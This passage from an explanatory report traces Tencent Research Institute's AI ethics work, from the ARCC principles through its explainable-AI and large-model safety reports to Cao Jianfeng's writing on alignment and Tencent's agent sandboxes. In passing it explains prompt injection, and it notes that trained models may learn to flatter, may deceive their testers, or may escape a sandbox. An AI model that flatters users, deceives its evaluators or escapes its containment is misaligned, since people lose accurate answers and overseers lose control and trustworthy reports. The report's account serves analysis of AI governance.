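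The closest match in wording is that Ma used "reliable" and "controllable", and the committee opened by calling for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". But the government had already called for AI to develop safely, reliably and controllably in its national plan of July 2017, more than a year before Ma spoke. New America also notes that "safe and controllable" was used more widely in Chinese digital policy. Ma may well have borrowed the government's language, or both may have used terms that were common at the time. Explainability is no better as evidence, since AI principles around the world included it.

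ARCC's more distinctive ideas are a better test of Tencent's influence. The committee did not adopt the rule that different audiences need different amounts of transparency, and it did not mention AGI or superintelligence by name. It did warn against data and platform monopolies, a sensitive subject for Tencent that ARCC leaves out. The alliance's draft also warned against them, even though Tencent was a vice-chair. Tencent may still have influenced other passages or argued privately for softer wording, but the published texts do not show whether it did.

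The state also set the timetable. Its 2017 plan aimed to have initial AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessments in place by 2025, and a fuller system by 2030. The institute published its book four months after the plan and ARCC the following year. Both offered ideas for work the government had already announced.

Research on Chinese policymaking is more useful than a search for copied phrases. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) found that a fairly stable group of people from government, universities and private companies shaped China's AI ethics policy, and that government actors cultivated and led the group. It described them as a community of practice, a group whose members learn from one another by working on shared problems. Qiao-Franco (2023), in *A community-of-practice approach to understanding Chinese policymaking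 on AI ethics*, added that Chinese principles such as privacy and fairness resemble Western ones but rest on different philosophical assumptions.

According to Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*, Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu give companies a larger part, arguing that regulators, businesses and social groups shape China's safeguards together. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can lead a group and still take ideas from its members. Neither shows how much any one company contributed.

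The 2017 book and its launch are the best-documented example of the institute's place in such a group. Contacts with CAICT could carry the institute's ideas to officials and the government's priorities back to the institute.

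## From explainable AI to large models: reports and public work since 2022

The 2018 principles promised users an explanation of how AI affects them but left open how engineers would produce one. On 21 January 2022, the institute returned to this problem in a report on explainable AI, the study of methods that help people understand why a model gives a particular result. In the institute's *腾讯发布国内首份可解释 AI 报告* (2022), Tencent called it the first Chinese report on the subject and promised a detailed account of how to open the "black box" of algorithms, in theory and in practice.

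### Explaining a decision

Some automated decisions are easy to explain. If a bank refuses every applicant who has missed two payments, it can give that as the reason. A neural network's decisions are harder to explain because they depend on millions or billions of numerical settings, none of which a person can interpret on its own. Engineers can use a simpler model instead, though it is often less accurate. They can also estimate afterwards which parts of the input affected the result most, for example by marking an area of a medical scan. These estimates can mislead, because a doctor may find the marked area convincing even when the network relied on something else.

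Chinese law had recently made the problem more pressing for internet companies. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, people can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and can refuse a decision made by automated means alone. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022.

Two days later, the institute and Tencent AI Lab ran an online forum on trustworthy AI. According to Jiqizhixin (2022), a Chinese AI news site, Wu Bingzhe of the lab and Wang Huanchao of the institute presented Tencent's work together. Cao Jianfeng (曹建峰), a senior researcher at the institute, then chaired a discussion of the legal requirements for explainable AI and of its links with fairness. The panelists were a law scholar from Renmin University, a computer scientist from Tsinghua and the lab's chief scientist for medical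 AI.

The Tsinghua scientist, Cui Peng, also gave a talk that offered an engineering reason for explanation. Cui said that the models with the best results on their training data often rely on weak correlations, which may fail when the data change. A model might learn to recognise a disease partly from marks left by one hospital's scanner, and then do badly at another hospital. Cui's field, stable learning, uses methods from the study of cause and effect to find relationships that hold in both places. On this view, an explanation is useful to the developer as well as to the patient or loan applicant, because it can expose an unreliable correlation before the product is released.

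The joint presentation at the forum is good evidence that the institute's lawyers and Tencent's engineers were working on the same problem. The lab's Trustworthy AI Technology Center was hiring staff and interns to work on fairness, explainability and robustness. But the presentation does not show that the lawyers' conclusions changed what the engineers built.

### The large-model report of 2024

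In July 2023 the Chinese government issued interim rules for generative AI that required developers to register public chatbots and image generators. By then Tencent had its own large model, Hunyuan. At the end of January 2024 the institute and its partners released the *Large Model Safety and Ethics Research Report 2024*, the institute's most substantial known work on the risks of these systems.

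Ding covered the report in two successive issues of ChinAI, his newsletter of translations. The first, *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024), lists the institute's co-authors as a Tsinghua University school, a Zhejiang University lab, Tencent's Hunyuan model team and Tencent's security group, Zhuque Lab. At least one Chinese citation puts Zhuque Lab first and the institute second, so the security engineers may have led the work. Their knowledge of real attacks would have been useful to the institute's lawyers. The Hunyuan team was helping to write about the risks of its own product, and it is unclear how much of the text the two universities wrote or checked.

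English translations of the title use either "safety" or "security", and Ding used both. The Chinese word, 安全, covers protecting a system from attackers as well as protecting people from the system. The report dealt with both. According to Anderson (2024), in *Tencent Report*, it covered protecting a model's source code, other assets and the development environment, as well as ethics and aligning models with human values.

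On security risks, the report highlighted a list of ten critical vulnerabilities in applications built on large language models, compiled by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an international non-profit group. Its best-known entries include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, and the poisoning of training data. Ding later noticed the same list in a report with authors from CAICT and two ministries. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, he takes that report's use of the list as a sign that Chinese scholars and policymakers follow foreign work on AI governance closely.

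The OWASP list was a practical choice for a company about to put a model into many products, because engineers can test for each item. It is less useful for judging what a very capable model might do on its own or what a user might do with its help. For example, a model can resist every attack on the list and still give accurate advice on making a weapon.

### Value alignment

Ding's second issue, *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment in Large Model Security & Ethics Research Report* (2024), appeared a week after the first. Value alignment means making an AI system's behaviour fit human intentions and values. It concerns what the system itself tends to do, and so goes further than the 2018 commitments, most of which concerned what developers and users should do around a system.

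Cao, who had chaired the 2022 panel, made the fullest case for value alignment in *From Principle to Practice*, an article in the 2025 volume of the *German Law Journal*. He argues that China should make alignment a pillar of its AI governance. China already has many laws, ethical norms and company rules, but in his view they mostly react to harm or rely on outside enforcement. Alignment would build constraints into the system itself, which matters more as AI becomes able to act with less supervision.

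He discusses two methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. In Constitutional AI, developed by the American company Anthropic, the model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and AI judgments replace many of the human comparisons.

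Both methods have limits, according to Cao. The reward used in training may not match what the developers want. For example, if people tend to prefer flattering answers, a model trained on their choices will learn to flatter. Training data may be biased, and a model may deceive the people testing it. Cao also raises problems that better engineering would not remove. People disagree about morality, their views change, and there is no agreed way to combine many people's values into one standard.

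His proposals include technical standards for alignment, guidelines for "ethics by design", a term the institute had used in 2018, and more money for safety research. He also wants companies to include alignment assessments in the documents they file with regulators. This last proposal is the most concrete and the most likely to affect companies, but it makes the disagreement over values harder to avoid. Chinese regulators already test generative AI before its release. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by a Beijing-based safety organisation, describes tests for discrimination, commercial violations and content that goes against "core socialist values". If officials added alignment to this process, a model could pass by respecting the state's political limits, whether or not it was honest with users or safe in other ways, so regulators would need to test for those qualities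 separately.

The article is the closest available guide to how someone at the institute understood alignment, but Cao published it under his own name. The Berggruen Institute's biography, *Jianfeng Cao*, lists him as a research fellow at Tencent Research Institute from 2015 to 2026, which includes the volume's year. Shenzhen University, where he now teaches law, presents the article as its own faculty's work.

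### What the institute published next

The 2024 report dates from a time when most people encountered large models as chatbots. The institute's later publications gave more space to business uses and less to safety. In July 2024, Tencent published *2024大模型十大趋势* (2024), a report on ten trends in large models. Its editorial board included Si, three people from Tencent's cloud business and a professor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The trends included larger computing clusters, AI companions, humanoid robots, and games as a training ground for agents, which are AI systems that take actions to carry out tasks.

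The report's tenth trend was alignment, which it presented as an important competitive strength for large-model products and as a question for the future of artificial general intelligence. The commercial argument has some merit, because a bank or hospital will not buy a model that misbehaves in front of customers. But buyers pay only for the kinds of alignment they can see, so a company that relied on this argument would have less reason to spend money on rare or distant dangers, or on harm to people who are not its customers.

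In his article on Hunyuan that September, Si described the model's "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text, making a very large system cheaper to run. He also promoted Yuanqi, Tencent's platform for making and distributing agents, and described the company's work on models for retail, education and finance. That month the institute released a report on AI and sustainable development that proposed a framework for humans and machines to live together. It later wrote a 2025 report on large models in finance with the accounting firm KPMG, and another on AI in advertising, an important source of Tencent's revenue.

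No later institute report as large as the 2024 one is known to focus on AI legislation, the safety of agents or the risks of advanced AI. The institute may well have discussed all of these in the shorter pieces it publishes on its WeChat account. CAICT, its partner on the 2017 book, was more visible on extreme risks. According to Concordia AI, CAICT published a report on the safety of foundation models in September 2024 and three more on AI development and governance that December. They addressed the loss of human control over AI and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

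The institute's main known event of 2026 was a forum about work, "Living with AI", which it held on 26 May with the law faculty of the University of Hong Kong. More than 300 people attended. According to HKU Faculty of Law's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026), Si spoke about individual experience and organisational change, and Christopher Yoo of the University of Pennsylvania also gave a keynote. The organisers released a research report on how AI is changing organisations, *From Super Individuals to Super Teams*. Other sessions covered the economy, how to establish what is true, and the gap between medical AI and its use in practice.

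The forum's case studies included Tencent's own WorkBuddy and products or experience from Laiye Technology and Workstream. Companies that use such tools can supply details that a survey would miss. But they are likely to be among the more successful users, and a seller has little reason to present a customer who gave up. The cases can show how a company might reorganise around AI, but not how often this works or what happens to the employees it no longer needs.

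### Cao's five safeguards

Cao had left the institute by August 2026, when he published an essay on algorithmic decisions in *Qunzhong*, a Communist Party journal in Jiangsu province. The essay, part of *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026), lists his affiliation as Shenzhen University, so it is not the institute's work. But it takes up several of the institute's earlier themes and is more specific about what companies should have to do.

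Cao wants stricter rules where risks are higher and proposes five safeguards, starting with transparency. He says companies should disclose when people are dealing with AI or reading its output, and explain the results of decisions where necessary, but need not publish source code or trade secrets. This is close to the institute's position in 2018. Cao adds that the duty to explain should grow with the effect of the decision, and asks for detailed requirements in lending, hiring and medicine. He also sees transparency as a source of evidence for researchers studying AI deception and other risks.

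His next safeguard is value alignment, which he wants developers to build into data cleaning, training and safety testing. He writes of "welding" values such as honesty and fairness into the base of the system. The metaphor suggests more certainty than his journal article supports, where he discusses faulty rewards and models that deceive their testers. If those problems remain, developers cannot assume that training has fixed a value in place and need ways to catch failures afterwards.

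Cao suggests that companies report serious AI accidents and share what they learn, an approach he borrows from industrial safety and the monitoring of medicines. A provider would have to report promptly if an algorithm caused major damage or showed serious signs of escaping control. Because algorithms change faster than regulators can follow, he also wants companies to set up ethics committees, name a person responsible for safety and carry out internal audits.

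Cao holds that people must keep the final say in decisions about life, liberty and other major interests. A doctor may consult an AI diagnosis but must sign the prescription, and a judge may use software to find similar cases but must give the ruling. A signature is weak protection if the doctor has thirty seconds to check each case. Cao tries to address this by requiring "meaningful" participation, but he does not say how a regulator would measure it. He expects the boundary between efficient automation and human control to become a central problem as AI agents grow more independent.

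Cao's last safeguard, which would cost AI companies the most, is to treat AI systems as products and hold their developers and providers liable for damage caused by defects. A victim would have to prove the defect and its link to the damage, but not that the company had been careless. The 2018 principles stated only that people harmed by AI should get help. Product liability would give companies a financial reason to test more, but courts would find it hard to decide what counts as a defect in a system that can answer the same question differently each time. Cao acknowledges that legislators would have to revise the legal concepts of product, producer, defect, damage and causation.

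### Who runs AI safety at Tencent

The institute writes about AI safety, and other parts of Tencent build the protections. Tencent AI Lab, a technical group, had helped with the institute's 2017 book and the 2022 forum. In March 2026 an internal notice dissolved the lab, apart from its centre for working with universities, according to Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026). Some of the staff moved to the Hunyuan team under Yao Shunyu, the company's chief AI scientist. It is unclear what happened to the lab's Trustworthy AI Technology Center, or whether anyone now does its work on explanation and fairness.

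Tencent names Tech for Good as the foundation of its current Responsible AI Principles. That phrase is the clearest trace of the institute in the principles, which do not mention the institute or ARCC. Under the five principles, AI should serve humanity, and Tencent will manage misuse and risks to privacy, data security and fairness. It will also respond to dangers throughout development and use, tell users what AI can and cannot do, and work with others in the industry on standards.

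The new text deals more with company procedure than ARCC did. It refers, for instance, to "safety red lines" and to a mechanism for identifying risks during research, deployment and operation. Such a mechanism is more useful than a general wish for reliable AI, provided that it can stop a release. Tencent does not disclose what the red lines are, who decides that a model has crossed one, or what happens next. The company has also dropped some of its 2018 promises. It still promises users explanations, but no longer commits to letting them challenge a decision or to helping them if it causes harm. The clauses on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are gone too, although these systems were much more remote when the institute wrote them.

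Zhu Dianjun, a Tencent vice president and the company's editor-in-chief, described its technical safeguards at a government-backed cybersecurity event in Jinan on 15 September 2026 (Zhao Guangli, *腾讯朱殿君：模型能力越强，安全责任越重*, 2026). He said engineers keep the data for training, cleaning and running models separate to prevent leaks, and secure hardware protects users' information while the model is running. A firewall checks an application's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other attacks, and further systems filter content.

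Tencent runs agents in a "sandbox", a closed environment that limits what the software can reach and blocks abnormal actions. Staff approve an agent's tools one permission at a time and keep a record of what it does. Security teams also check skills supplied by other companies. Zhu summed up the aims in four Chinese terms meaning visible, controllable, trustworthy and traceable. Like the terms of 2018, all four begin with the character 可, but only "controllable" (可控) appears in both sets. Zhu used it more narrowly, for limits on what an agent has permission to do.

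Such limits may be the more useful control for now, because they can restrain an agent whether an attacker has hijacked it or its training has gone wrong. They do not improve the agent's goals, and they work only if the agent cannot escape the sandbox. Zhu was also describing products that Tencent sells, including its agent security centre and model firewall, and gave no test results or failure rates in the reported remarks. Zhu credited the work to technical and security teams and described no role for the institute.

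No known document shows that the institute's research changed a Tencent product or delayed the release of a model. The 2024 report is the most likely to have done so, since the Hunyuan team helped write it and could have applied its advice directly. But the team could equally have described what it was already doing. Tencent also had outside reasons to act. As Concordia AI explains, companies must give Chinese regulators access to a public generative AI system before launch, and both provincial and national authorities must approve its registration. In December 2024, Tencent and 16 other companies signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, with few details of how they would carry them out. Even if Hunyuan became safer after January 2024, separating the institute's influence from the regulators' demands would require internal records, such as a launch review that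 cited the institute's advice.
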